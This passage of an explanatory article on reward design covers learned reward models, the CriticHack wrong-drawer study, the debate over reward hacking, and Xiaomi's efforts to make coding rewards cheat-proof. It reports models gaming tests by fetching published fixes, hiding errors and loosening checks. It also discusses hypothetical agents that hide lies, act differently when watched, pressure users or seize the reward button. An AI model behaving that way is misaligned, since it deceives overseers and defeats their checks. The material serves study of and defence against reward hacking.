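|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 |
| With safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| With safety instructions | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
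| With safety instructions | Chosen by the model, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| With safety instructions | Chosen by the model, best of 16 versions | 1.83 |

Without randomization, the reward written with safety instructions let the robot run, but the one written without them did not. With the same human-chosen randomization, the human-written and machine-written rewards produced almost identical speeds, so most of DrEureka's advantage came from better randomization. The human-designed policy also had to learn a range of speeds, which may have disadvantaged it at 2 metres per second. The researchers had to run all 16 versions on the robot to identify the best one.

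In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. DrEureka's policies rotated it 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. However, they dropped the cube after an average of 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

### Rewards fitted to judgments and videos

Some goals are easy to recognise and hard to measure. For these, engineers can train a neural network to produce the reward. When the judgments are choices between two clips, as in OpenAI's work on human preferences, the network gives each clip a total reward, $R_A$ or $R_B$, and training adjusts it until the formula

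$$P(\text{person picks } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

matches the choices. If people pick A 73 percent of the time, the fitted difference is about 1. If they cannot tell the clips apart it is 0, which is how a hand that hovered in front of an object could earn as much as one that gripped it.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and describes several other sources of reward. In reward sketching, a person draws a curve over the timeline of a recorded attempt to show how close the robot is to finishing. A network trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection of attempts. Other networks learn from attempts labelled as successes or failures, and their predicted probability of success is used as the reward. VIPER trains a model to predict expert videos, then rewards a robot when the model gives the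 robot's own video a high probability. Some methods need no training on robot data and measure how well a camera image matches a written description of the goal.

Across the survey, a high score is weaker evidence of success when the score is easier to obtain. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, but they stay close to the intended task. A neural network can score every frame, but its scores may be unreliable for behaviour unlike its training data.

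### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on such a score. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the arm failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further open, the researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure.

The reward came from Robometer, a network that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt and the instruction. For comparison, other runs used a reward that a person can write in one line. It measured how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1. Both sets of runs started from the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and the researchers evaluated every policy on the same 512 test cases.

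Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. The hand-written reward raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. RoboReward-8B, a second visual model, had the same fault as Robometer. The researchers then ran the policies, except the one trained with RoboReward-8B, on a physical Franka arm without further training, for 120 trials each.

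| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Robot: success | Robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the robot, Robometer and the hand-written reward differed by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. The difference in success was too small to distinguish from chance.

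An engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer was going well. The usual test of a reward model's accuracy looked good too. That test picks a random success and a random failure and asks how often the model scores the success higher. Robometer got 85 percent of these pairs right, but only 54 percent when the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, little better than guessing. Of the 424 failures in the test set, 352 were attempts that achieved neither drawer opening, and Robometer ranked successes above those 91 percent of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average:

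$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.54 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been 76 percent.

### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy when training penalizes moving away from a reference policy. The best policy multiplies each attempt's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average reward of the attempts it could replace.

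On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer openings 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures therefore averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, if every attempt earned its group's average and $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers would be 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-drawer openings and 1.4 for other failures. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, success would rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer openings from 14 to 23 percent. Both increase at the expense of the other failures, so wrong-drawer openings can become more common even when Robometer scores them below successes.

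The rule is only approximate for real training, which can also create new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues tested it on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the relevant comparison was between their scores. In one layout, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in that layout but not in two others. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the first layout and fell from 18 percent to zero in the others. A designer who had tried only those other two layouts would have concluded that Robometer was a reliable reward.

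Across both tasks, the rule was right in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and seven of those predictions came before training.

With a weaker penalty, the very highest scores matter most. In a separate set of experiments, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A change that large would be hard to miss, but the milder case is more misleading because the policy does get better at the task.

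### Putting the other drawers back

The researchers' fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's final state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it started and the middle drawer still shut.

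With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the hand-written reward. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for ordinary Robometer training. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong stacks disappeared. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from the reset. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

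The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and a way to tell which objects the instruction names. A simulator with that much access can also measure the drawer's opening directly, so the repair is less useful for this drawer than it may seem. It should be more useful for tasks where the objects are known but success is hard to express as a formula. The reset also hides damage to other objects, so a robot that knocked over a vase on the way to the drawer would receive no penalty.

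Another remedy is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Luo and colleagues used a small success classifier instead of Robometer, starting from a different policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. The classifier had learned from 384 labelled attempts, some by policies already trained on learned rewards, so its examples could include the failures that such training produces.

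### How often researchers test for exploits

Very few others have done anything similar. Wan and colleagues call the question of how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops tracking the task "largely undeveloped". The search for papers for their survey ended in early July 2026, before CriticHack appeared. Developers report the robustness of their own reward models, and no shared benchmark compares them. All the accuracy figures and improvements in trained policies that the survey collected came from attempts that nobody had selected to fool the scorer.

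The survey proposes scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of models not used in training. If the training reward rises by 0.20 and the panel's score rises by 0.05, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's score. This comparison would reveal an error in the training reward that the panel doesn't share. But RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer openings and successes the same average score, 0.95, so adding it to a panel would do little to reveal Robometer's error. CriticHack avoided this problem by measuring the drawers.

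### Where the work goes

| Approach | Work it reduces | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Anticipating every new situation | Writing a reward that works in known situations, and supplying a model of those situations |
| Rewards written by language models | Choosing terms and adjusting their weights | Defining success, stating safety requirements, building or checking the simulator |
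| Learned reward models | Expressing success as a formula | Collecting judgments or examples, writing instructions, looking for failures that resemble success |

Language models most clearly reduce the repetitive work in reward design. An engineer no longer has to adjust a long list of penalties by hand, train overnight and try again, because a language model can run hundreds of such trials. On simulated benchmarks, the resulting rewards often perform better than those supplied by experts. The search takes much more computation, though, and people still have to decide what counts as a good result.

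With learned visual rewards, more of the work comes at the end, when someone has to find out what the policy has learned. Luo and colleagues' check for growing failures uses 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, few enough for a person to label from video. But that person has to know to label opening the wrong drawer separately, because the check cannot detect it if it is labeled as just another failure.

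## The debate over how much to engineer by hand

Researchers disagree about how much of a reward people should design by hand. The debate involves three claims that are easy to confuse: a simple reward can produce a capable agent, it can produce the behaviour people want, and people should stop writing rewards. Steven Byrnes, a prominent critic of the hands-off view, accepts the claim about capability but rejects the other two.

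### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the general method overtakes the hand-built one in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton concluded that people should build in only methods for discovering how the world works, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or other agents.

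The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that people had designed useful structure into the successes too. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Sutton allows for that kind of structure, so the two differ mostly about how much of it to add.

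Sutton's evidence concerns how to reach a goal. In chess and Go, two of his main examples, the rules already determine who has won. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) extends the lesson to the goal itself. He argues that researchers have to stop writing rewards by hand, because reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if every new task needs its own hand-written reward.

His own examples show how hard that is. The reward for the Go program AlphaGo was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. But rule sets for Go differ in rare cases, and researchers had to choose one that lets software score any game. For Dota 2, a team battle game, experts picked several signals and weighted them by importance. An agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while. For the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers first rewarded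 progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a collision, so they added a reward for passing. They also had to turn racing's loosely defined rules of sportsmanship into code.

Sutton's argument applies to only some of these terms. The extra Dota signals mainly saved computation, so a team with ten times as much might do without them. More computation would not give a racing agent a definition of unsporting driving, because that definition is part of the goal. Mathewson takes a similar view. He expects people to keep supplying rewards and wants better ways to collect their judgments, such as asking them to describe goals or rank attempts. These methods would replace the hand-written formula but still rely on human judgment. The wrong drawers in CriticHack show that a reward learned from judgments also needs checking.

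### A kitchen robot that keeps the kitchen clean

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the best-known case for simple rewards in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, memory to find utensils, and social skill to persuade children to make less mess. They suggest that the exact choice of reward matters little, because many simple goals demand a wide range of abilities in a complex world.

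A robot could also keep the kitchen clean by locking the family out. This would require much the same perception, memory and social skill, so the hypothesis could be entirely correct even if the robot behaved in a way the family didn't want. The example supports a claim about capability but gives no reason to expect the intended behaviour.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called even the claim about capability "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it rested on repeated assertion. He has a point, because the hypothesis sets no limit on how much experience the agent may need, so a reward could be enough in principle but require too much experience to be useful.

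AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language, was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Its success is good evidence that a simple reward can produce great skill, at least when software can check every answer and the program starts from human examples.

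### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton themselves distinguish capability from intended behaviour in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that pursuing a single reward does not, on the surface, give people an AI they can steer toward whatever they want, and they propose a two-part solution.

The first is to use *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's results. Many language models learn from experts who judge an answer before anyone acts on it. An expert who reads a cake recipe and underrates it will teach the model to avoid it, however good the cake would have been. Someone who eats the cake can correct that mistake. Silver and Sutton therefore think that relying on these early judgments limits an agent to strategies that its judges can appreciate.

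Some robot experiments support grounding rewards in measurements of the environment. The arm in CriticHack learned better from a measurement of the middle drawer than from a network's rating of the video. But the boat in CoastRunners also learned from a signal in its environment, the game score, which was measured perfectly. Grounding a reward protects against evaluators that are easily fooled, but the designer can still pick the wrong thing to measure.

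In the second part of the proposal, a neural network would make that choice by selecting and combining signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might reward some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. If the assistant at first counted only steps and wore the user out, the user would complain and the network would start to give weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of learning in this way.

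Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support to correcting an incomplete objective over time, since frequent small revisions can keep it useful. But the user has to notice the problem, and the correction has to come before the damage is serious.

Sutton went further at a 2023 panel, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, where he disputed the common belief that letting AI systems set their own goals would be catastrophic. He argued that people with different goals manage to find common ground, and that AI systems might as well. His argument is about how people and machines could live together, and it doesn't help someone who needs a robot to carry out a particular task.

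### Every reward in the space may be bad

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents like those Silver and Sutton describe could become extremely powerful, but he thinks Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling them would fail. An assistant rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the assistant a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

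In his view, adjusting the reward with feedback doesn't solve this. He imagines a reward that combines 100 measured quantities, with a second learning system choosing the weights. If every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help.

Most of the argument depends on that "if", which Byrnes supports with examples instead of a proof. For today's weaker agents it is false, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards did no harm as the networks grew. Byrnes accepts that present methods work. In what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", people train the agent, watch what it does, and if it misbehaves, switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Bora's work on his humanoid followed this pattern. Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can foresee that people would switch it off or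 change it, because it could then behave well while they watch.

A small calculation shows why watching matters. Suppose a lie gains an agent 1 point, and the designer subtracts 10 whenever someone detects a lie. If $q$ is the chance of detection, lying changes the expected reward by

$$1 - 10q$$

so it pays whenever $q$ is below 10 percent. The designer meant to penalize lying, but the code can only penalize getting caught. An agent that learns to hide its lies has as much to gain as one that learns to stop telling them, or more. Byrnes makes this point in words in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025).

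Daniel Dewey argued in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014) that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment fits this principle, because a reward that seemed adequate for small neural networks failed abruptly with larger ones. But the principle is weaker than Byrnes's claim that nobody yet has a reward that would be safe for a very powerful agent.

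Byrnes also warns that a correct reward might not be enough. The agents he has in mind choose plans by consulting learned estimates of future reward, which can be wrong about situations they have never met. People who refuse an addictive drug are an everyday example, since they avoid something their brains would reward. (Turner's argument that training need not produce a reward-seeker excludes agents that plan with a model of the world, so the two don't directly conflict.)

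Byrnes's remedy is more research into what the reward should be. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on that question and the rest on how to maximise the reward. He proposes studying the innate drives in the human brain that make most people care about others and follow norms. If those drives act as a reward function, this suggests that a suitable reward can exist. Byrnes has hypotheses about how the drives work but no design for a reward function, and he acknowledges that there may be no suitable reward for an AI.

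### What the replies dispute

Byrnes illustrates how well human brains learn by comparing a person, who can learn to drive in about 30 hours, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Several readers objected that the learner has already spent more than a decade seeing, moving and watching other people drive. Engineers have also spent a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers. One reader concluded that reward functions explain little of the gap. Byrnes has said that he never meant to attribute the gap to reward functions, so the example doesn't support his case for reward design. The objection does suggest that engineers can change the environment as well as the reward.

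A commenter on Byrnes's essay about Silver and Sutton doubts that developers can build extremely capable agents without first solving much of the reward hacking problem. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, had a reward that it could hardly cheat, but an AI trained to do research with a poor reward might learn to write papers that look good and code that doesn't work. Reward hacking would then hold back capability, and developers would have to fix it to make progress.

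Byrnes replies that people could hold a reward button and press it once they are sure the work has succeeded. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, they could wait until the money is in the bank. Rewards would then be rare, but he expects advanced agents to cope. The button would work until an agent became able to seize it, and by then the agent would be dangerous. He doesn't think the button would produce good research on AI alignment, because experts in that field still can't agree on which arguments are right.

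The disagreement is ultimately about how easily people can check work that they could not do themselves. The commenter thinks checking is much easier than solving in many fields. For robots, the difficulty of checking depends on the fault. Anyone can see that a cheetah is on its back, but an engineer might take months to discover that a gait wears out the motors. Byrnes and the commenter agree that the debugging loop will probably handle near-term problems.

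### Can one number express the goal?

Some goals cause trouble even for a designer who knows exactly what they are. Suppose a delivery robot passes people at two points in a corridor. The designer doesn't mind whether it keeps left or right, as long as it does the same both times. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for left and right at the first point, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ the rewards at the second. Then

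$$J(LL) + J(RR) = l_1 + l_2 + r_1 + r_2 = J(LR) + J(RL)$$

If both consistent policies beat both inconsistent ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are always equal, so no choice of the four numbers works.

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that, for several ways of defining a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one of their examples, an agent must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also give an efficient method that, for a known finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

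The corridor problem disappears if the robot's state includes which side it chose first, because the code can then give 1 point for a match. The theorem's limit therefore applies to rewards that lack the relevant memory, and designers can often add that memory to the state. For example, a penalty on jerky commands requires the state to include the previous command.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when a sum of rewards can represent someone's preferences. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for expected utility, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The fifth concerns how preferences change when the same step comes before different futures. Hard limits can violate continuity, one of the standard conditions. Suppose a designer would accept no added risk of injury, however small, for any gain in speed. If the penalty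 for an injury is 1 million points, a robot that could gain 1 point from extra speed would still accept any added risk below one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it. This is an argument for keeping such limits outside the reward, though few designers hold so strict a preference, since any robot that moves carries some risk.

*Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply to Silver and colleagues, argues for keeping a separate score for each objective. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) brought the case to alignment researchers in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. For example, a robot might have three ways of handing someone a cup, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and gentleness. In a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, the balanced way always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum will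 choose the balanced way. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores will choose it.

The code could calculate that lower score at the end of the episode and give it as a single reward, provided the state includes the running totals. The example is therefore a stronger argument against weighted sums, which most walking rewards use, than against single numbers. Separate scores do let a designer see what the robot is giving up and change the priorities later. The reply also warns that maximising one number carries unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour, even if it produces intelligence. Separate scores reduce that risk only for objectives that someone has listed.

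Mathewson points out that even when a reward function can express the goal, it may be impractical to find or so sparse that an agent never earns any reward.

### Irpan's verdict, eight years later

Irpan wrote in 2018 that he told people reinforcement learning couldn't solve their problem, and that he thought he was right at least 70 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, he said, methods designed for a particular field nearly always worked faster and better than reinforcement learning. One example was a 2012 controller that planned its movements with the simulator's own physics. He thought its behaviour compared well with that of a learned policy, which he estimated had taken 6,400 processor-hours to train. He conceded that the comparison was unfair, because the learner had no access to the physics. But he saw the same pattern at Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots then relied on classical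 control. A general method makes little use of what engineers already know, so it has to learn from experience what they could have written into the code.

That verdict is out of date for walking robots. Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train them, and many of the policies work on real hardware. Boston Dynamics announced in 2024 that its four-legged robot, Spot, combined a learned policy with its classical controller. Flying robots have made similar progress. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that their drone had won races against three human champions.

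Irpan had listed conditions that make success more likely, and these robots meet the first, a nearly unlimited supply of experience. Simulators provide it easily, much as Sutton would have predicted. Computation has replaced much of the work of designing a gait, but many learned policies still send their commands through a conventional joint controller, and people still write the rewards. The racing drone's reward had terms for progress, keeping the next gate in view, smooth commands and crashes, and the reward for Bohlinger and Peters' walking robots had 23 terms.

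### Cleaning up the environment

In software tasks, the basic reward can be almost as simple as in Go. A language model tries to repair a program and earns 1 point if the tests pass and nothing if they fail. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large models trained partly in this way, shows how much work it takes to make such a reward trustworthy. In one case, a model that had to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer release of pytest and looked up the published fix.

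Xiaomi's team tried to remove such opportunities before training. They deleted build logs, caches and later versions of the code that might reveal an answer, and cut off network access. They also checked the tests by having a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent judge the solutions independently. The tests might be too weak if the second agent rejected a solution that had passed, or too strict if it approved one that had failed.

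A third agent then searched the cleaned environments for ways to cheat. It found many that the team had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more. The team repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. Repairing the environments has an advantage over penalizing detected hacks, because an exploit that no longer works earns no reward even if a detector would have missed it.

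The team kept auditing during training. For most coding tasks, the model makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. In a smaller group of four, suppose three attempts pass, one by copying a leaked answer. The average is 0.75, so the copied answer gets an advantage of +0.25. If a grader confirms the copying and sets its reward to zero, the average falls to 0.5 and the copied answer's advantage becomes −0.5. Training then discourages it as much as an honest failure.

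Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the run. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so that could still mean up to about 500 hacks per step. The figure also excludes any hacks the graders missed. The team did not repeat the full run with each defence removed in turn, so the figure doesn't show which defence mattered most.

Xiaomi did not give up hand-written reward terms. For some tasks, the reward is

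$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

where the last two factors score the quality of the code and the way the model worked. Multiplying them means that good style can't make up for a failed test. Successful answers can also lose reward for being much longer than other successful answers to the same problem. People chose the size of that deduction, the length at which it starts and how steeply it rises. Further rules penalize badly formed commands.

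One comparison suggests that some of this judging is necessary. The team trained the smaller model on coding tasks with and without a grader that compares successful answers. Without the grader, answers rapidly grew longer and the pass rate stopped improving. Separate audits found that models trained without it increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass the tests. Models trained with it tended to make smaller changes that were easier to maintain. The pass-or-fail reward did not cover everything a programmer wants from a repair.

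Much of the work has therefore moved to screening environments and auditing training, though reward terms are still used. Software agents now do much of that work, under rules that people set. Grading alone cost about $330,000, or 12.7 percent of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget.
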